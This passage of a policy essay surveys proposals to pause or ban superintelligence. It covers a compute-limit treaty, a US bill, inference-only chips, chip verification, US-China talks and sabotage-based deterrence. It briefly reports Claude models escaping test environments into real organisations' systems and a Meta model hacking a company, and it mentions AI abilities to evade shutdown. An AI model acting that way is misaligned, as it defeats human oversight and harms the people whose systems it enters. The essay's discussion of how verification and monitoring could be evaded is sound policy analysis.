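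The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put them all in monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips anywhere else, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 working at half its top speed does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22 and ten weeks to reach 10^23. The chip limit would therefore make forbidden runs difficult, but it would do little to stop medium-sized runs that lacked the required approval.

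The treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier to hide, because limits on compute alone would not stop developers from finding better methods. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers.

A free society would find this part hardest to accept. American law provides a precedent, having treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The rule has not always worked. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and gave up when similar information appeared elsewhere. Machine learning is also a far larger field than bomb design, and most of it is harmless.

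The United States and China would be the first members of a council that runs the treaty, and other countries with power over AI could join later. The two countries could each gather their own evidence about the other. Members would use sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against countries that refused to cooperate, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if nothing else worked.

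Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The treaty would also create some new openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they don't expect that to happen, and they include a version that builds up in stages.

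### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act needs only American lawmakers to agree. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. By then their office could cite several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models escaped test environments run by other companies and got into the real systems of three organisations, and a Meta model had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test.

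The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had written its rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The department would monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt work on AI that replaces humans in developing new AI.

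People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. A court would dissolve the company and cancel its charter, and it could never do business again. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

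Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The same report said the bill was unlikely to pass. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Democrats' new majority would be more receptive to it, but Trump could still veto it. Casar is still pushing for the bill, and replied "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" on the day Amodei published his second essay, according to Common Dreams.

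### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to the science magazine Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. People could keep using AI during the pause, which would last about ten years.

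A chip can be good at running a model but bad at training one, because training requires more of it. To run a model, a chip combines the user's input with the weights without changing them. To train one, it does the same calculation, works backwards from the error to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly. It repeats these steps a huge number of times.

Training adjusts a model's weights in tiny steps, so it needs precise arithmetic. Suppose a chip stores numbers to only two decimal places, and that this is accurate enough to run a certain model. If training should raise a weight from 0.50 by 0.001, the result, 0.501, rounds back to 0.50. A thousand such steps should bring the weight to 1.50, but on this chip it stays at 0.50.

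Training also takes far more memory than running a model. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each weight because it stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. Running the model may take one byte per weight. At those rates, a model with a trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes in training and 1 terabyte in use.

Training chips also have to work together as one machine. At every step, each chip must share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A model with a trillion weights needs tens of thousands of chips. Users' questions are independent of one another, so small separate groups of chips can answer them. A designer can therefore leave out high precision, much of the memory and the fastest links between groups, and still have an excellent chip for inference.

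Google's history shows that training and inference hardware differ. Its first AI chip, announced in 2016, was for inference and did 30 times as much work per watt as the graphics chips of the day. Google built a different chip for training, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Graphics chips remain the usual choice for training, while companies with a large, steady inference load often do better with specialised chips, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

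The extreme case is a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits. One such chip, the Taalas HC1, runs its model about ten times as fast as a graphics chip, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint that these chips make limited commercial sense today because companies replace their models so often. A pause would remove that problem.

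Governments could enforce the switch because few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing them, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. China has tried harder than anyone to build the whole supply chain at home, but Fithian says it still needs components from abroad.

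Existing chips are a bigger problem. Governments would have to register nearly all of them, check that none were used for training, and retire them as inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian thinks purchase and tax records would reveal most of these chips. It also helps that a violation would have to be enormous. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for perhaps four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A violator who diverted 10,000 chips would need three to five years to match it with the same methods, though better algorithms would shorten that.

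A hardwired pause has an advantage over a pause that only limits training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) observes that computing power keeps growing during an ordinary pause, so each year a secret project would need less time to catch up with the most advanced AI built before the pause. If a state's stock of chips doubled annually, 2% of that stock would be eight times as many chips after three years. Under a hardwired pause, the stock of training chips would shrink. That would also reduce the hardware overhang, which is the main worry about what happens when a pause ends.

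Inference-only chips would leave two gaps. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that worked. These chips could produce the attempts, so the developer would need only a much smaller number of illegal training chips to adjust the weights. Holliday suggests restricting the chips to approved models, which would stop this because a half-trained model would not be on the list. But even with this hardwired pause on training, a company could make an approved model more capable by giving it more computing power to reason with.

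### Medical and economic costs

People who object to a pause often start with AI's medical benefits. Three members of a US Chamber of Commerce commission answered the 2023 letter in a piece for the American Enterprise Institute. They cited the Cleveland Clinic, where they had heard about AI that could detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about its use in developing treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

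Most of that would survive any of the four proposals. None would take away existing models, and a system that reads scans is nowhere near superintelligence. The draft treaty would restrict research the most. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, probably took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so its makers would not have needed permission. ESM3, a model that designs new proteins, took 1.07 × 10^24, just over the treaty's ceiling. Fithian and his co-authors would allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use chips capable of training AI for work they had declared in advance.

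The loss would be larger if superintelligence itself would cure most diseases. Assuming it would end all deaths at once, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to expect the pause to remove most of it. The assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that a ten-year pause is much harder to justify than a one-year pause for anyone who thinks the risk is small.

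The economic cost would depend on which proposal governments chose. Under a hardwired pause, chipmakers could keep selling chips, and AI companies could keep selling AI while saving what they now spend on training. But investors have bought shares in these companies in the hope of much better models, and with about 40% of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI, a sudden announcement could do a lot of damage. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen also warn that companies with already approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

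### What counts as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar have already had to change the definition in their American bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their 3 September summary of the plan, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Today's frontier models arguably match most people on a broad range of tasks, so that wording could have banned products already on sale.

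By 23 September the definition covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that has the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. This is better, but the announcement does not specify which humans the AI must outperform. A model might outperform the average adult in most domains but the best specialist in only a few. The second criterion describes the danger directly, but nobody can safely test for it, since only a catastrophe would confirm that a model meets it.

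Vagueness matters more when the penalty is 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't let ordinary people know what it forbids. Agencies usually fix this by writing precise rules, and the new department could do that.

The draft treaty and the hardwired pause avoid the problem by regulating compute and chips, which inspectors can count. But they also forbid many things that are not superintelligence. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is clear, for example, but it would stop the protein model ESM3. At present, a government cannot have a rule that is both easy to apply and aimed closely at the danger. For a short pause, the clear rule seems better, because it would delay a few harmless projects only briefly. Over decades, the losses from stopping harmless work would add up, and governments would need a more precise test.

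### How a pause would end

In June, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, asked what the pause would be working towards: how much alignment research would have to achieve, how well people would have to understand what happens inside a model, and who would judge. Anthropic accepted that a credible pause needs answers to these questions but did not supply them, and Hahn thinks that without them a pause is just a deferral.

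Scientists have successfully ended a research pause before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on which experiments needed which precautions, and American guidelines followed in 1976. The pause was short because the biologists could list specific worries and match a laboratory precaution to each. Nobody has such a list for superintelligence. The closest equivalent is a requirement that developers show they can reliably monitor a model, which OpenAI wants as its first threshold.

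The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Fixed dates make a pause easier to agree to, because each side knows what it is giving up. But they are a bad guide to safety, because researchers might need as little as three years or as many as thirty to make AI safe.

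The Sanders-Casar bill's condition for ending its pause has a different weakness. The new department must first have clear rules, and a president chooses who runs the department. A president who disliked the pause could have the department write weak rules in a few months, while one who liked it could let the work drag on for years. Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, opened within about three months of its law passing in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have far fewer staff to inherit.

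Under a sensible compromise, governments would set a date for the pause to end unless they renewed it, and publish the tests that developers must pass before then. Developers would know what to work on, and a government that wanted to prolong the pause would have to say which test developers had failed.

### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. That may make a modest American slowdown workable, but a lead of a year or so would run out long before a ten-year pause ended.

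China's position is therefore decisive, and it is not encouraging. In early December Chinese AI researchers rejected calls from Altman and Amodei to slow down and asked for targeted safeguards, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). The headline quotes one view that "development is paramount". Fithian and his colleagues studied only the case where each government wants to pause if it can be sure that the other is pausing too. He says that cutting off supplies could slow a superpower determined to carry on, but that this would be much harder than reaching an agreement. Holliday thinks a temporary American pause might interest China in a longer one.

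Smaller countries are less of an obstacle. Very few could build a frontier model without American or Chinese help, and the two governments together could offer them access to AI for permitted uses or threaten them with sanctions.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why this would fail, since four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it took effect. The article attributes the small number to American protection, which made it unnecessary for most allies to build a bomb. This seems largely right about the past. But the draft treaty also relies on something other than signatures, namely American and Chinese power and control of a product that almost nobody else can make. The article's better point is that allies restrain themselves when they trust their protector, and it is doubtful they would trust Washington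 and Beijing to run AI for everyone.

### Whether a pause is infeasible and undesirable

Amodei's two objections need separate answers, since a pause could be possible and still be a mistake. Fithian, Holliday and Eichengreen dispute the claim that a pause is infeasible. They accept that each country would be tempted to cheat, but point out that the two governments would deal with each other year after year, and that a country that gained by cheating now would lose later when the agreement collapsed.

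Suppose each side gets a benefit of 3 a year while both pause and 2 a year when both race, and a side that cheats secretly gets 4 a year until the other finds out and both race. If detection takes one year, the cheat gains 1 and then loses 1 in every later year, so it soon ends up worse off than if it had kept to the pause. If detection takes five years, the cheat gains 5 before losing anything, and a leader who expects to be out of office by then may not care about the later losses. A fixed end date makes cheating more attractive, because nobody can punish it in the final year.

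The argument also assumes that cheaters can be punished later. If a few years of secret progress gave a cheater a decisive strategic advantage, it would never be punished. So the people who most fear superintelligence, because they think it would be overwhelmingly powerful, have the least reason to rely on future punishment. They need cheating to be nearly impossible at the necessary scale, which is why the number of chips matters so much to the hardwired pause.

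Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will, which could change quickly if AI-driven cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure. So far, neither the US nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI by law. In that sense Amodei is right that a pause is infeasible today, but he has considerable influence over whether it remains infeasible.

Amodei worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if democracies paused alone. This objection is much weaker against a pause that China has joined and that inspectors can check, although the United States would then give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues concede. A pause would mostly delay the benefits of AI. The main disagreement between Amodei and supporters of a pause is about safety, where he is more confident. Scher and colleagues think that nobody is on course to align a superintelligence, in which case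 even a slower race would end badly.

Amodei promised that his company would stop if it could not build AI safely. Any company that might have to keep a promise like this has a reason to want chip registers, agreed tests and a way of checking rivals in place beforehand, even if it opposes a pause now.

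## Checking that limits are kept

Rivals will keep to a pause only if each can find out whether the other is cheating. Verification means checking that a company or state is keeping to an agreed limit. Most proposals for AI focus on chips because inspectors can count them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the work into tracking new chips, finding those that already exist, and making sure nobody uses known chips for forbidden work.

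### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at these few sites could record each chip's serial number and follow it through testing and packaging to the building where it will run. Each type of chip needs a fixed amount of memory, so inspectors could check their count against deliveries from the memory makers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the known factories.

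A registry would record every sale of a chip until the chip was destroyed. Ansari (2026), who rates 20 methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks a registry needs engineering work but no new science. Many chips now go missing. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, nearly four-fifths of the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, have ended up in China.

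Inspectors would also need to know who uses each chip, because companies rent chips out. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also sells Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies' billing records already show who rented which chips and for how long, but a customer who spreads the work over several providers may not look suspicious to any of them.

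A registry records where a chip should be, and a timing test can check whether it is there. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a cryptographic signature that only it can make. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply.

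Servers could check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A cheat can delay a signal but can't speed it up, so a distant chip can't easily pass for a near one. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years, and Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would know it was missing but not where it had gone.

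### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they have to find out what it is doing. Training chips must constantly exchange data, so training and inference differ in their patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software using these patterns recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the computers' owners were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who are.

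Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose the software watches 1,000 clusters of chips, of which 10 are secretly training a model, and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag nine or ten of those 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide where to look, but an alarm alone would not be enough to accuse a government of cheating.

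Governments could instead make training impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. American officials once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside small approved groups. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights produces a terabyte of updates at each training step, which would take 17 minutes to send at that speed. Over a run of 100,000 steps, sending updates would take more than three years. Text to and from users would still pass easily. But researchers are quickly learning to train with much less communication, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

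A stronger check is to repeat some of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and records the data it used between them. An inspector picks intervals at random, repeats the training, and sees whether the weights match. If the developer had faked 1% of the intervals and the inspector repeated 300, the chance of missing every fake would be about 5%. However, both sides have to trust the computers that repeat the training, and the developer does not want a rival to see its weights. The method also checks only the work the developer declared, so inspectors would need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

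A meter inside each chip that counted operations would be better still. H100s already have counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the owner's software can access them. One design for a chip that stops working unless regulators renew its licence would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype of secure metering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. By that estimate, a project that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

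| Stage | Usable now | Needs engineering work | Needs research | Only an idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Watching for new factories, restricting their equipment | Full control of production | | |
| Sale | Analysing trade records, export controls | Chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers | | |
| Location | Monitoring the power use of large sites | Timing test in software | Timing test in tamper-resistant hardware | |
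| Use | Inspecting sites, recognising training by cooperative owners | Recognising training by owners who cheat | Repeating training, counting operations on the chip, remote off-switches | Chips with limited connections, training runs that start only when several governments approve |

Ansari based the ratings on a review of published work, and the methods a treaty would need most are among the least ready. Governments could start with less secure hardware. Ansari argues that it only has to show when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and doesn't have to withstand every attack. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let its rival's inspectors confirm this. This would be very reliable, but Barnett points out that the state would also lose the income from running existing models.

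### Finding hidden data centres

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding the others is the hardest job. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The large sites that Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the total.

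Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like the buildings around it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Known data centres at least this large |
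|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere in between |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In the one published test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software examining satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, since they can also use informants and intercepted messages, but a state that tried to hide a site would make their work harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

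### How much cheating would matter

Anyone breaking the limits to match GPT-6 Astra would need what OpenAI used, more than 100,000 chips for perhaps four to six months. OpenAI has another 400,000 coming, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, says that a model significantly beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, anyone cheating would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

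A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need three to five years with the same methods, so inspectors who missed it in its first year would still have at least two years to find it. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond.

The chips that nobody can account for are more worrying. If one state had secretly collected a million of them, and they were as good as Astra's, it could repeat the training in two or three weeks. No state is likely to have done so, because these chips probably belong to many owners. Still, nobody could rely on a treaty without a thorough count of existing chips.

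### How long a compute threshold holds

The smallest violation that matters gets smaller every year, because algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If an ability takes 10^27 FLOP today and the yearly factor is g, it will take 10^27 ÷ g^t after t years. The table also gives the number of H100s that could do the training in three months, assuming each does 10^15 operations a second.

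| Years from now | FLOP at 3 times a year | H100s for three months | FLOP at 60 times a year | H100s for three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 127,000 | 10^27 | 127,000 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 42,000 | 2 × 10^25 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 1 × 10^26 | 14,000 | 3 × 10^23 | 35 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^25 | 4,700 | 5 × 10^21 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^24 | 520 | 1 × 10^18 | 1, for about 20 minutes |

Sixtyfold gains seem unlikely to continue for five years, since anyone with a single chip could then repeat today's largest training runs within hours. But even at the slowest rate, the site needed for a three-month run falls below 10,000 H100s, the size that satellites reliably detect, in a little over two years. A violator willing to train for longer would need even fewer chips.

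Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a firm ceiling on training compute. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another proposal at 10^25, and two at 10^27. The compute needed to reach a given ability falls over time. An ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fit under the 10^25 ceiling in about four years at the slowest rate or 13 months at the fastest, and under the 10^24 ceiling in about six years or 20 months. The 10^27 ceilings would not rule it out even now, although both proposals require a licence for any run above 10^25. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

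### Why some proposals also restrict research

A compute threshold would last much longer if algorithms stopped improving, so the draft treaty also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) looks at how inspectors could enforce such a ban. Scher, the treaty's lead author, supports a halt but does not claim that checking research would be easy.

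He guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people obey laws and investors avoid illegal projects. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would make the 10^24 ceiling last about 60 years instead of six at the slowest rate, and about 17 years instead of 20 months at the fastest.

Research is harder to inspect than training because it needs far fewer chips. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than 8 H100 chips. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. A researcher could discover a better method on equipment that the treaty allows, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster. New training methods are also harder to detect than chips, which are identical and can be counted, because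 a method may be a few lines of code that resemble legitimate work.

Two things help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs a bigger cluster. And probably at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to interview those whose work is closest to the forbidden kind. This second advantage may disappear if AI does the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and AIs are much easier to hide than human researchers. But few people would object to intensive surveillance of an AI system.

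Scher lists 28 measures and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best way to find secret projects. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, with no right of refusal. No country has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would comply.

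Scher prefers automated checks for companies that declare their work. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also review training on monitored clusters for methods unknown before the agreement. A secret group could still make a discovery with its few chips, but it could not apply it on the world's largest clusters without someone noticing.

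Many of these measures would be dangerous if misused. Scher acknowledges that software that monitors researchers' computers could help a government suppress work it disliked. A short pause would not need most of them, because at threefold progress a 10^24 ceiling would hold for about six years without any control of research. They become necessary if progress is much faster or the pause is meant to last for decades.

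### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have started to talk about AI but have not published anything an inspector could check. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

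On the same day, Trump ruled out slowing down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up to others. Any agreement with inspections would require the United States to open its data centres, so his position is a bigger obstacle than the state of the technology.

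The dialogue was due to meet again in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Afterwards, Trump spoke of joint guardrails without saying what they were. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

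No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Neither government has published a text that limits the size of a training run, requires a country to declare its chips, or admits foreign inspectors to a data centre.

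One difficulty in talks between the United States and China is finding the right people to talk to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that at least eight Chinese agencies have a stake in AI policy, but none clearly has the authority to assess the risks of frontier models. The American process for evaluating models is voluntary and incomplete. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least a year or two and does not expect them to produce a single arms control treaty.

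### Whether a treaty is possible

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI and wrote a risk assessment for the US government, interviewed leading arms control negotiators. They concluded that the United States and China will not sign an AI treaty if things continue as they are. On Liron Shapira's podcast, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority.

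Some American critics oppose binding limits on AI agreed with China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies broke them. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports continued talks but warns against binding commitments and verifiable metrics. It compares the talks to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was useful for communicating in a crisis but not for producing treaties.

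Dodge and Hochberg's argument is strong against an agreement that relies on each country to police itself, but much weaker against one that relies on counting chips and watching data centres, which doesn't require anyone to trust Chinese courts. Their argument also suggests that whistleblowing would work less evenly than Scher hopes, since a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would take a much greater risk than an American one.

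Supporters of a deal reply that verification makes an agreement possible. The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers because satellites could count them, and both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Congress approved those limits by an ordinary resolution, without the two-thirds vote a treaty needs. An AI agreement could be approved the same way, although a later president could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

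The Harris brothers are closer to this view than their verdict on treaties suggests. They expect a deal after a disaster, such as an AI-driven blackout that kills two million people. Trump and Xi would then both want to stop, but each would need to be sure the other had. Jeremie Harris says "today we do not have the verification technology" for this, so the brothers want the United States to prepare it in advance. josefely also sketches an agreement that would follow a warning shot. It combines checks each country can make alone with checks that need the rival's cooperation.

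If the disaster came in 2028, the negotiators would have satellites, power records, human inspectors and the option of switching data centres off, but not chips with secure meters. Those tools might be enough for a short halt. Before then, governments could take a cheap step that Barnett recommends and build a registry of where the chips are. A registry needs no agreement with a rival, and it would take too long to build in the middle of a crisis.

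## Deterring rivals and denying them chips

A chip registry is one of the few steps a government can take before its rival agrees to anything. Harsher steps include threatening to sabotage the rival's attempt to build superintelligence and refusing to sell it the chips it would need.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a national policy on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state with the only superintelligence would either control it and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would fear for their survival either way, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. In their view, no government that expects this will bid for dominance.

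*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate AI. The paper argues that this standoff already exists, because rivals could fairly easily damage the huge data centres that frontier models need. It expects attacks to escalate in steps.

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where.
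2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with the data or the training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks: hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it.
4. Physical attacks: missiles or saboteurs destroy data centres, which the three think would probably be unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities: the attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

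The early steps let a state show how worried it is while its rival can still back down.

Sabotage does not help against terrorists, who have no giant data centres to attack. The second part of the strategy is therefore nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from such groups by tracking chips and guarding models' weights. The third is competitiveness, in which a country uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and makes more of its own chips, so that it doesn't fall behind or depend on a vulnerable supplier.

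The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower attacked because the other would still have had enough missiles left to destroy it. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks before its rival has the weapon. Michael Mazarr, who studies deterrence at the research organisation RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the Cold War's logic. He thinks peace lasted because striking first was pointless, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal response to danger.

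Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, because the risk of losing the project deters either way. They also say that the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with, while the United States and China both have them.

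The threat works only if a rival knows what would provoke an attack, the attacker notices the provocation in time and can do enough damage, and a state that backs down is safe afterwards.

### Knowing when to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without people. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had already pointed out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. A country could approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify a war.

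Claude came to lead 26% of Anthropic's AI research within months, with people still involved in every area. Chinese military leaders tracking that increase would have had no obvious point at which to act.

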